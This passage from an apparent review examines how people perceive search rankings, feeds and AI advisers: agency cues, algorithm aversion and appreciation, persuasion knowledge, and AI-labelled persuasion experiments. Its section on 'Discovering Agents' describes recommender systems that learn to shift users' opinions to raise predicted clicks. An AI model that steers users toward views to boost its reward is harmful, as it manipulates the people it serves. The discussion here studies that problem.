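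Willard and Russell-Wilks add that thinking of a mind in this way takes effort, and that people mostly do it when they lack a simpler causal explanation. Search users usually have one. For example, the page lists results about back pain because the user typed "back pain".

Bad outcomes also make people look for someone responsible. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Morewedge had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Players more often believed that their partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good. This held even when the human partners had no money at stake, so a belief that people are greedy and computers are not is unlikely to explain it. In further experiments, participants were most likely to think that another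 person had influenced a gamble when they lost. As an everyday example, Morewedge says in Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* that people who lose an important file may feel that the computer is out to get them, but they rarely credit it when they find a file easily.

### Checking a results page and a feed

Someone looking at a page of search results or a social media feed encounters these cues unevenly.

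| Cue | Results page | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Face or voice | Usually none belonging to the search engine | Many, but they belong to the people who post |
| Response to the user | Immediate, after every query | Often delayed and hard to connect to any one action |
| Self-started movement | Little until the user types | New posts appear, and videos may start by themselves |
| Efficient pursuit of a goal | Hidden, because the user can't see what the order achieves | Hidden for the same reason |
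| Unpredictability | Usually low, because the results match the query | Higher, because it is often unclear why a post appeared |
| Bad outcome | Hard to notice when the better pages are missing | Easy to notice, but the user can blame the writer |

Responsiveness is the cue that a search engine provides most fully. It reacts to nearly everything the user types, as reliably as Johnson's lump reacted to the babies. But adults have learned from things like light switches and lifts that plenty of mindless things respond at once. A results page also lacks the lump's fur and its ability to turn by itself. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite other research suggesting that people need several cues before they detect an agent. A search engine might therefore seem more like someone if it answered in a human voice than if it showed a list, even with the same ranking.

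The pursuit of a goal is hidden for a different reason. Babies could recognise the ball's goal because they could see the barrier and that jumping was an efficient way past it. A shopper sees the order of a list but not the profit on each product, so a ranking by profit and a ranking by quality can look identical to her. If the shop printed its profit margins beside the prices, she might be able to tell what the shop was aiming for even without seeing a face.

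Bad outcomes are just as hard for her to notice. Suppose she buys the third remedy on the list and it works fairly well, but a cheaper and better one was in thirtieth place. She has lost money but sees nothing wrong, so Morewedge's effect isn't triggered. A seller whose product drops from third to thirtieth place is much more likely to notice the ranking and wonder who is behind it.

A ranking system's influence is also harder to notice in a feed because the feed is full of real people. If a post makes a reader angry, she already has an agent to blame.

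### Goals without the appearance of an agent

Whether a system is directed at a goal depends on how it works, not on whether people see it as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is perfectly shaped to reduce the flow, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

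Their basic example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It can go either way, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is there, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

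*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives the mouse a chance of only 0.30. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It would also reverse its choice if the ice became so slippery that *p* fell below one half. The mouse passes the test because it adapts to what its actions lead to.

Kenton and colleagues then separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else. If the experimenter breaks the connection between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to how slippery the ice is. This shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

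If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat carries on as before and makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that once software has finished learning, the fixed program usually isn't an agent under their definition, but the program together with its training is.

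A ranking system fits this pattern. In the feed with the dog photo and the political insult, the insult came first because replies had a high weight. Suppose people stop replying to insults and start replying to dogs. A scoring model that nobody updates will keep predicting replies to the insult and putting it first. If the company retrains the model on the new reactions, the dog photo will rise. So the model passes the test only together with its retraining, with predicted reactions as the goal. When engineers also change the weights after seeing experiment results, they are part of what adapts. The agent is then partly software and partly staff, which may be one reason users find it hard to picture.

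The definition also sharpens the question of whether a feed makes people hostile on purpose or as a side effect. Suppose insults drew as many replies as before but no longer made anyone dislike the other party. If the system would still rank posts in the same order after retraining, it was not steering toward hostility. If the order would change, perhaps because hostile users come back and reply more, then hostility was at least a means to its goal. Researchers couldn't easily run this experiment on real people, but they could run it on simulated ones.

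Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a 2021 proposal by Everitt and colleagues for making recommenders safer. The fear was that a recommender rewarded for clicks would make users more predictable by pushing them toward extreme views. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then seem not to increase the reward.

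Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from records of past clicks, as is common, those records already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people had changed differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the recommender would have learned to show different things. They interpret this as goal-directed influence on people. A model built another way could avoid the problem, although the original diagram of the system would be the same. Their argument shows that the recommendations can depend on how people's opinions respond, but not which opinions the system would promote or how strongly.

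A definition under which a thermostat and its designers form an agent is arguably too generous, but it is more useful than a stricter one to a user deciding whether to be on guard. Kenton and colleagues mention an account by Ngo that includes self-awareness and planning, which many feeds would fail. Yet an influence that adapts to its own effects will tend to find whatever works on her, whether or not it is aware of anything.

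By this standard, the large triangle in Heider and Simmel's film was not an agent. It was a piece of cardboard that someone moved a short distance between exposures, and it would not have responded if the smaller triangle had run the other way. Yet people immediately saw it as a bully. A feed that a company keeps retraining does adapt, even though it looks like a list.

### What users believe about real feeds

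Eslami and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know Facebook filtered their friends' posts. The researchers then showed the users everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed, so they could see what the feed had left out, which the shopper cannot do. Some had already noticed that certain friends seemed to have gone quiet, and took this to mean that they weren't as close as they had believed. As Morewedge's results would suggest, these users looked for an agent behind something unwelcome, but they settled on a friend because they could see no other candidate.

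Awareness of algorithms has probably grown since then, as arguments about "the algorithm" have become part of ordinary politics, but people can know that an algorithm exists and still misunderstand it. *Algorithmic Systems in the Digital Society* (Kruikemeier, Boerman and Bol, 2021) summarises a large survey by Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, which found that misconceptions about media algorithms were very common in the Netherlands, and more common among older people, women and people with less education. Users with such misconceptions may be suspicious of the wrong thing.

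Many people also fail to recognize advertisements, the one part of a results page where a commercial interest is openly disclosed. Lewandowski and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, asked 1,000 German internet users to mark the advertisements on screenshots of Google results. Only a small percentage could reliably tell them from the other results, even though the advertisements were labeled, and most knew little about how Google makes its money. Search engines have since changed their labels, so the failure rate may have changed too, but a user who doesn't know that companies pay for placement has little reason to look for a label.

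Other users do see someone behind the recommendations. For *Folk Theories of Algorithmic Recommendations on Spotify*, Siles and colleagues (2020) talked to Spotify users in Costa Rica and found two main "folk theories", as researchers call people's informal explanations of how a system works. Some users pictured Spotify as a social being that could recommend music because it watched them, while others pictured a machine that they could train.

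People who see a person in the software may or may not question it. If they think of it as a being that watches them, they might see it as a spy, or as a friend who knows their taste. In the terms of Sperber and colleagues, they have a source whose competence and benevolence they could check, and they may conclude that it has both. Someone who thinks of the software as a machine she trains has less reason to ask about its motives, because she thinks of its goals as her own.

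### Reading intent into a silent choice

People think about motives even when an influence has no face or voice, as with a box that someone else has already ticked. The ticked box sets a default, which is the option people get if they do nothing, such as enrolment in a pension plan or registration as an organ donor. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, asked people to imagine choosing the default for organ donation. Those who favoured donation were more likely to make everyone a donor unless they opted out. Other participants, who learned only which default a policymaker had chosen, took it as an unspoken recommendation and inferred that the policymaker thought people should do what the default set.

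Shoppers can use the same inference to resist a seller. Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, argued that a default can make people think about what the company is trying to achieve. In their experiments, the size and direction of the default's effect depended on whether people thought this way, and a default could even make them less likely to choose the option it favoured. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice Architecture 2.0*, generalise the point by describing the arrangement of options as an implicit social interaction, in which people try to work out the intentions of whoever arranged them.

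These findings are strong evidence that people can be suspicious of something without a face. They fit Willard and Russell-Wilks's interpretation of the 1944 film, in which viewers thought about the people who had moved the shapes rather than the shapes themselves. They also show that seeing a person behind an arrangement can make someone either more or less compliant. For example, an employee who takes the pension default as advice from a well-meaning employer is more likely to accept it.

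People have less evidence of an agent behind a ranking than behind a default. A pre-ticked box on a form is a sign that someone made a decision, because the designer could have left it empty. But every list has something at the top, so a shopper can easily suppose that her own search put it there. Defaults also tend to have an obvious author, such as an employer or a government, whereas the order of a feed comes from a company, its engineers, a trained model and everyone who writes for it. If people infer motives mainly when they can see that things might have been arranged differently, then letting shoppers sort products by price or date instead of "Recommended" should make them more likely to wonder what the shop gains from its recommendations.

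## Do people take advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person?

A shopper who realises that software picked her recommendations still has to decide how much to rely on them. Psychologists have studied this mostly by giving people similar advice from an algorithm and from a person. When people give the algorithm's advice less weight, researchers call it algorithm aversion, and when they give it more, algorithm appreciation. Both occur, and which one appears depends a good deal on the task and on whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Hardly any of the experiments have involved an algorithm that serves the interests of someone other than the person it advises.

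### Measuring the weight of advice

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another estimate of it as advice, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance toward the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a man guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, is advised that it holds 140, and settles on 120. He has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it.

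Someone who receives advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average their own estimate with that person's, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Most people give it less. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier research in which people moved only 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward the advice. People can therefore give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little.

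The measure requires a first answer and a separate piece of advice. Someone looking for a back-pain remedy in an online shop usually has neither, because she had no order of her own in mind before the page loaded. Nobody can calculate how much the shop's ranking influenced her, so these experiments apply to rankings only by inference.

### Before and after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play an admissions officer and predict from real applications how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In the first of five studies, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their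 own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with a dollar paid for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. Yet those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. Their confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest why.

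| | No practice | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

People lost confidence in the model when they saw its mistakes, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly change their confidence in themselves. The same happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model on that task. When people chose between the model and another participant, seeing either one's mistakes lowered their confidence in that forecaster, but made them significantly less likely to choose that forecaster only when it was the model. Even people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster were significantly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it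 perform, in three of the four studies that compared these groups.

Unrealistic expectations probably contributed. In the largest study, participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly.

Logg and colleagues left out the practice and gave everyone identical advice, changing only its description. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below his actual weight. Some read that this was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. They then repeated the comparison with more subjective questions.

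| What participants estimated | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and the researchers expected the opposite. In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. They chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88 per cent of the time, and over their own 66 per cent of the time. The exception was 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

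The papers by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues are compatible, though they are often set against each other. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and later writers cited this as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. But Logg and colleagues point out that people in those studies who had not yet seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or had no preference.

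People can give an algorithm more weight than a person without being gullible. Logg and colleagues told some of another 671 participants that their advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others that an algorithm had based it on all 314 estimates. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more, even though they followed it more.

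For rankings, the important feature of the 2015 studies is that participants repeatedly saw a forecast and then the true outcome. A results page rarely reveals an error, and Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. A shopper may lose faith in a feed that keeps suggesting prams after her children have left home, but a list that favours profitable products shows her no such obvious error. Users may therefore remain like the participants Logg and colleagues studied, who had a favourable idea of algorithms and no experience to correct it.

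### What the combined studies show

The most informative attempt to explain the contradictions is *AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), which combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues proposed that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task requires attention to them as individuals. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50.

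These numbers mean that a randomly chosen person's response to an AI would be more favourable than another person's response to a human about 58 per cent of the time in the first kind of situation and about 36 per cent in the second. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples of the first, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples of the second. Jackson Lu, one of the team, attributes the preference for humans in the second to people's wish to be seen as unique and their belief that AI works by rote.

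Looking up a fact with a search engine fits the first kind of situation well. A personal feed is harder to place. What to watch or whom to follow is a matter of taste, which should make people prefer a human's suggestions. But people are less likely to believe that software can't know them as individuals when a feed has been trained on years of their own clicks. The Spotify users in Costa Rica who pictured the service as a being that watched them probably didn't think of it as impersonal.

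The true effects also vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* estimates that, with outliers removed, 80 per cent of new studies that met both conditions would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find people favouring humans. The supplement lists no included article later than 2022, so nearly all the evidence predates the mass use of chatbots.

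Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from about 119,000 people and found a small overall preference for humans, of 0.15 standard deviations. After adjustment for differences between the studies, acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that pace, a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years. The trend comes from comparing studies published at different times, with different tasks and systems, so it is weak evidence that any given person has become more trusting. It does suggest that a result from 2015 is a poor guide to how people respond today.

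People's preference can also depend on whether they have to decide to follow the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who had to decide whether to follow a recommendation from bystanders, who only evaluated content. Deciders generally preferred human advice, although less so when the decision had little to do with them personally. Bystanders showed no significant preference. Similarly, the other two meta-analyses found less favourable responses to AI when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes.

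Someone scrolling through a feed is arguably closer to a bystander, since she isn't deciding whether to take advice. Whatever reluctance people feel about acting on a machine's recommendation may therefore never arise, even though the feed's selection may change her opinions. That reluctance is more likely in an online shop, where she has to choose and pay.

Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, came close to testing this on social media. They showed 1,021 people a post about "digital immortality", which means talking to dead people through chatbots or avatars. The post appeared as a social contact's recommendation, as an algorithm's recommendation, as a "most read" item, or with no label. The label made no difference to how common or acceptable people thought it was to discuss the issue or act on it. Geber and Stahel also cite Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments,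 which found no clear difference in influence between AI and humans. So labelling a post as an algorithm's recommendation may have very little effect, at least on people's sense of what others think.

### Robots and invisible software

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms. Taken at face value, this counts against the worry that people are less wary of software with no body, because they favoured it less than robots. Appreciation was also stronger in countries with low unemployment and when each participant judged only an AI or only a human, while aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

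The comparison between robots and invisible programs is limited evidence, because nobody randomly assigned the same task to both across these studies. The robots in the pooled articles served restaurant meals and made small talk, while many of the algorithms screened job applicants or gave medical advice. People may mind a machine less when its task is serving a meal.

Other meta-analyses found the opposite effect for a related feature, human likeness. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI that looked human or used human-like language, although only 18 of their 287 results involved such systems. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that tourists were more averse to AI that was highly human-like or had a body. Part of the disagreement could arise because a robot can have a body without resembling a person, as a warehouse arm does, but this would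 not explain the tourism result about bodies.

Even a reliable difference would leave the main question open, because people can favour a source and still check what it tells them. A diner might prefer a robot waiter to an ordering app but be quicker to suspect the robot of pushing the expensive wine.

### Picking up a system's errors

Most of these studies record what people think of advice, or whether they take it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) also measured how the advice affected people's own judgement afterwards. Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second each and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers gave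 that answer 65 per cent of the time. The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer was an easy way to match them. When the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it classified every set as more sad.

New participants then judged 300 sets each. After each judgement they saw another answer and could change their own. The other answer came from either the program or a person, and the researchers told half the participants the wrong source. Each group had 50 people.

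| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | Rise in their own "more sad" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| Person | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 (no different from chance) |

The third column shows open deference, which depended mainly on the label. People changed their answers roughly a third of the time when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI, whether or not the source was one. The last column shows how far the answers people gave before seeing the source's response to the same faces had drifted from their answers before the interaction began. This drift was largest when the source was an AI and participants knew it, but it also occurred when they believed the AI was a person. Glickman and Sharot suggest that an AI's errors are easier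 to learn because they are more consistent than a person's.

This is more worrying for rankings than the effect of the label, because few rankings carry that label. A shop that always places its own brand near the top is as consistently biased as the program was, and customers might come to see that brand as the normal choice without ever deciding to trust an algorithm.

People were also bad at telling how much they had been influenced. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three programs in turn. One was accurate, one erred at random, and one overstated the figure by about 25 points. With the biased program, participants' own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before they had used any of the programs. They answered before seeing the program's estimate, so they could not have been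 copying it. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased program, for five times as long. Their error averaged 5.0 points and grew as they went on.

Participants said afterwards that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Perhaps participants noticed that the biased program was often wrong and so assumed they had ignored it.

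The third experiment most resembles a feed, because participants received no advice and only looked at a selection. They saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men 85 per cent of the time. The pictures appeared three at a time for a second and a half, to imitate scrolling. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

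These shifts are modest, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long they last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people classified images for a medical task, some with help from a biased system. Those who had help kept making the system's characteristic error after the help ended. In the dots experiment, by contrast, working with the accurate program improved people's own estimates. People absorb whatever the system consistently does, so the harm depends on what it is tuned to do.

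### Competence without a motive

Nearly all the research on algorithm aversion and appreciation concerns whether a source is competent, not whether it is benevolent. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments read that "an algorithm" had produced an estimate, with no hint that anyone would profit if they followed it. Dietvorst and colleagues described their model as the work of "thoughtful analysts", which encourages people to assume good intentions. Participants in both cases had good reason to question the quality of the advice, but no reason to question whose interests it served.

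The pooled studies can't fill this gap. Li and colleagues recorded 22 features of each result, including whether the system cost money, used private data or affected other people, but not whether the adviser stood to gain from being followed. Qin and colleagues didn't test that feature either.

*For Me or Against Me* is a partial exception, because it concerns fairness. In four of its studies, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from an AI rather than a human. One explanation is that people assume a machine has nothing against them. That assumption may be reasonable when the machine does not favour any outcome, but it would also help a shop whose software ranks products by profit. However, the decisions in these studies were about the participants, and accepting a rejection is quite different from believing a recommendation.

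Studies of perceived persuasive intent, in which researchers ask people whether they think a source is trying to influence them, address motive more directly. A judge-advisor experiment could also do this by varying both who gives the advice and whether the adviser earns a commission. Suppose the commission reduced the weight participants gave to a person's advice from 0.30 to 0.10, but reduced the weight they gave to an algorithm's advice only from 0.45 to 0.40. Researchers have so far measured differences like the one between 0.30 and 0.45, which might be sensible if algorithms give better estimates. The unequal reductions would indicate less vigilance toward the algorithm, because participants had the same reason to suspect both advisers but discounted mainly the person's advice. If the commission instead reduced both weights by the same amount, people could value algorithms' advice highly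 and still be as wary of a self-interested algorithm as of a self-interested person.

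## Do people suspect a machine of trying to persuade them?

A shopper needs persuasion knowledge, and has to apply it at the right moment, to discount a shop assistant's advice because she earns a commission. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) described how people acquire this knowledge and use it to cope with attempts to influence them. It shapes their opinion of both the persuader and the product. A compliment sounds different once a customer recognises it as a sales tactic, an effect Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning.

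The model treats a sale as a game between two players, each with their own goals. To find out whether people see software as such a player, researchers usually show them a message, credit it to an AI or to a person, and ask whether the source was trying to persuade them. In several experiments people suspected the AI less, but that hasn't reliably made its messages more persuasive. When people know that a political campaign is using an AI to change minds, they object to the AI more than to a human campaigner.

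### What makes a shopper suspicious

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that suspicion depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention the customer can spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a salesperson in the experiments flattered a customer either before a purchase, when the motive is obvious, or after it, when the motive is harder to see. Some participants played the customer, which kept them busy, while others only observed.

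When the flattery came before the purchase, both customers and observers were suspicious. When it came afterwards, customers were less likely than observers to suspect a motive, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere. Customers became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had reminded them of persuaders' motives, but not if it had reminded them of persuaders' tactics. The proposed explanation is that people automatically form a first impression, such as "she seems nice", but correcting it for her interest in the sale takes effort.

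On Campbell and Kirmani's account, someone comparing forty back-pain remedies on a results page probably won't suspect the ranking, because she is busy and nothing on the page reminds her of the shop's motive. The same is true of products that a human shopkeeper has arranged on a shelf. So if people question rankings less than they question salespeople, the reason may be that nothing reminds them of the seller's motive, rather than that a machine did the ranking.

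Salespeople are also a demanding comparison, because shoppers tend to distrust them. *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (Main, Guo and White, 2019) reviews evidence that shoppers are defensive even when nothing suggests an ulterior motive. Main's earlier *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, which used written scenarios, found that customers reacted to flattery after a purchase more negatively than the situation warranted. That is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, in which customers were trusting, although people reading about a sale may have more attention to spare than people taking part in one.

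In a field experiment by Main and colleagues, a man offered chocolates to 84 passers-by at a university. He introduced himself either as a consultant for the manufacturer or as a student research assistant. People who had worked in sales stayed for 3.7 minutes when he said he was a student but 2.8 when he said he was a consultant. People without sales experience stayed for 3.1 minutes in either case. Main and colleagues interpret this as defensiveness toward both, but these people may not have thought about his motives.

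Persuasion knowledge doesn't always make people sceptical. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies showing that thinking about a persuasion attempt can make a seller seem more credible. So a user who recognises that a ranking is meant to influence her might not trust it less.

### The belief that machines have no agenda

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar argues that people judge machines partly by the "machine heuristic", which Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, define as the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. They had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent presented as either a machine or a human. People were more willing to give the agent their credit card details when it was presented as a machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private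 information*, the effect was much stronger among people who believed in the superiority of machines, and disappeared among those who didn't. Sundar suggests that people expect a machine not to gossip or have designs on their information, and warns that whoever runs the machine could exploit that expectation.

The heuristic combines a belief about competence with a belief about motives. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) traces it to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better, and presents a questionnaire to measure it, developed in three studies with 1,129 people. Someone can hold that assumption without any belief about machines' motives. The heuristic also has a negative version, the belief that machines are too crude for subjective judgements. People who distrust other humans tend to take the more favourable view of machines.

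Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, asked about motives directly. They ran four preregistered experiments with 2,061 people (2,116 in the conference version of the paper). In each experiment, everyone read the same message, which opposed their own view on a political issue, but the researchers credited it to an AI for some participants and to a human source for others. In the first two experiments, the issue was universal healthcare and the AI was ChatGPT. The table shows the average ratings.

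| Perception of the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All six differences favour ChatGPT and are statistically significant. The difference in persuasive intent was 0.42 points when the human was another participant and 1.28 when the human was an expert. ChatGPT's rating barely changed between the experiments, so the difference grew because people suspected the expert more than they suspected another participant. People suspected ChatGPT less than either human, but they still thought it had some intent to persuade them.

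Participants in the third experiment saw a message about vaccination credited to either Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, or a social media influencer. Those who thought it came from Bard were more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share the message and look for further information. Differences in perceived bias, informativeness and persuasive intent statistically accounted for these effects. In the fourth experiment, the message was about gun control and was credited to either PaLM 2, another Google model, or an advocacy group. Crediting it to the AI again made people more receptive and more willing to share it. They also felt warmer toward the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer) and rated its traits more positively (4.81 compared with 4.45).

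Receptiveness, sharing and looking for information all measure openness to an argument, while the thermometer and trait ratings measure feelings about opponents. None of these measures shows that anyone changed their mind about vaccination or guns, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. Influencers and advocacy groups routinely try to persuade people, so almost any source might seem neutral by comparison. The comparison with another participant is the fairest of the four, and the difference in perceived intent was fairly small in that case.

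### Less blame for the same act

People also tend to attribute weaker motives to software when it does harm. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) described a fictional technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process systematically rated them lower. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had done the rating, and others that a self-learning algorithm had.

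| Rating from 0 to 100 | Human | Algorithm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motivation | 75 | 59 | 0.58 |
| Moral outrage | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |

These figures come from 770 people. The first 240 had not shown a significant difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues registered an extension and recruited more. Five further experiments, on discrimination by race, age and gender, found effects on outrage of between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. In the main experiment, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage. People were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated. Norwegian technology workers who knew more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm.

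But people's reactions to an algorithm can depend on who made it. Participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that suspicion depends on whether a motive comes to mind, and it suggests that a shop's reputation could affect how people judge its rankings.

The basic result is not settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite in four studies with 1,252 people, who saw more sexist motivation in the algorithm than in a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups of researchers. Prejudice is also a different motive from self-interest. A shop can steer a customer toward expensive products without disliking her. A customer who correctly believes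 that the shop's software has no feelings about her could wrongly conclude that its ranking has no purpose that conflicts with her interests.

### Does less suspicion mean more persuasion?

If people lower their guard toward an AI, the same message should change more minds when they think an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

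Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. It rose 1.0 point less in the AI group than in the human group, which is not a significant difference. The margin of error runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so the AI label could have made the messages slightly less persuasive but is very unlikely to have made them much more so. Older readers responded 3.1 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

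Conversation might give people more reason to think about the source. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held with an AI that tried to change their minds. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and in the other beliefs by 5, whether the researchers had described the source as an AI or an "expert". "Expert" was ambiguous, and in their comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the people given that description clearly referred to a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. But leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

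A later experiment found that people were persuaded less when they knew they were debating an AI, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues' results would suggest. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Everyone debated the same chatbot, but some thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a human, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

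People rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by 0.52 standard deviations, and as a greater threat to their freedom to think as they liked. Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite. They had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The excluded people's initial beliefs were no different, but those who remained had all believed a false story about who they were talking to, and may have been readier to believe other things too. This could have exaggerated the advantage of the human label.

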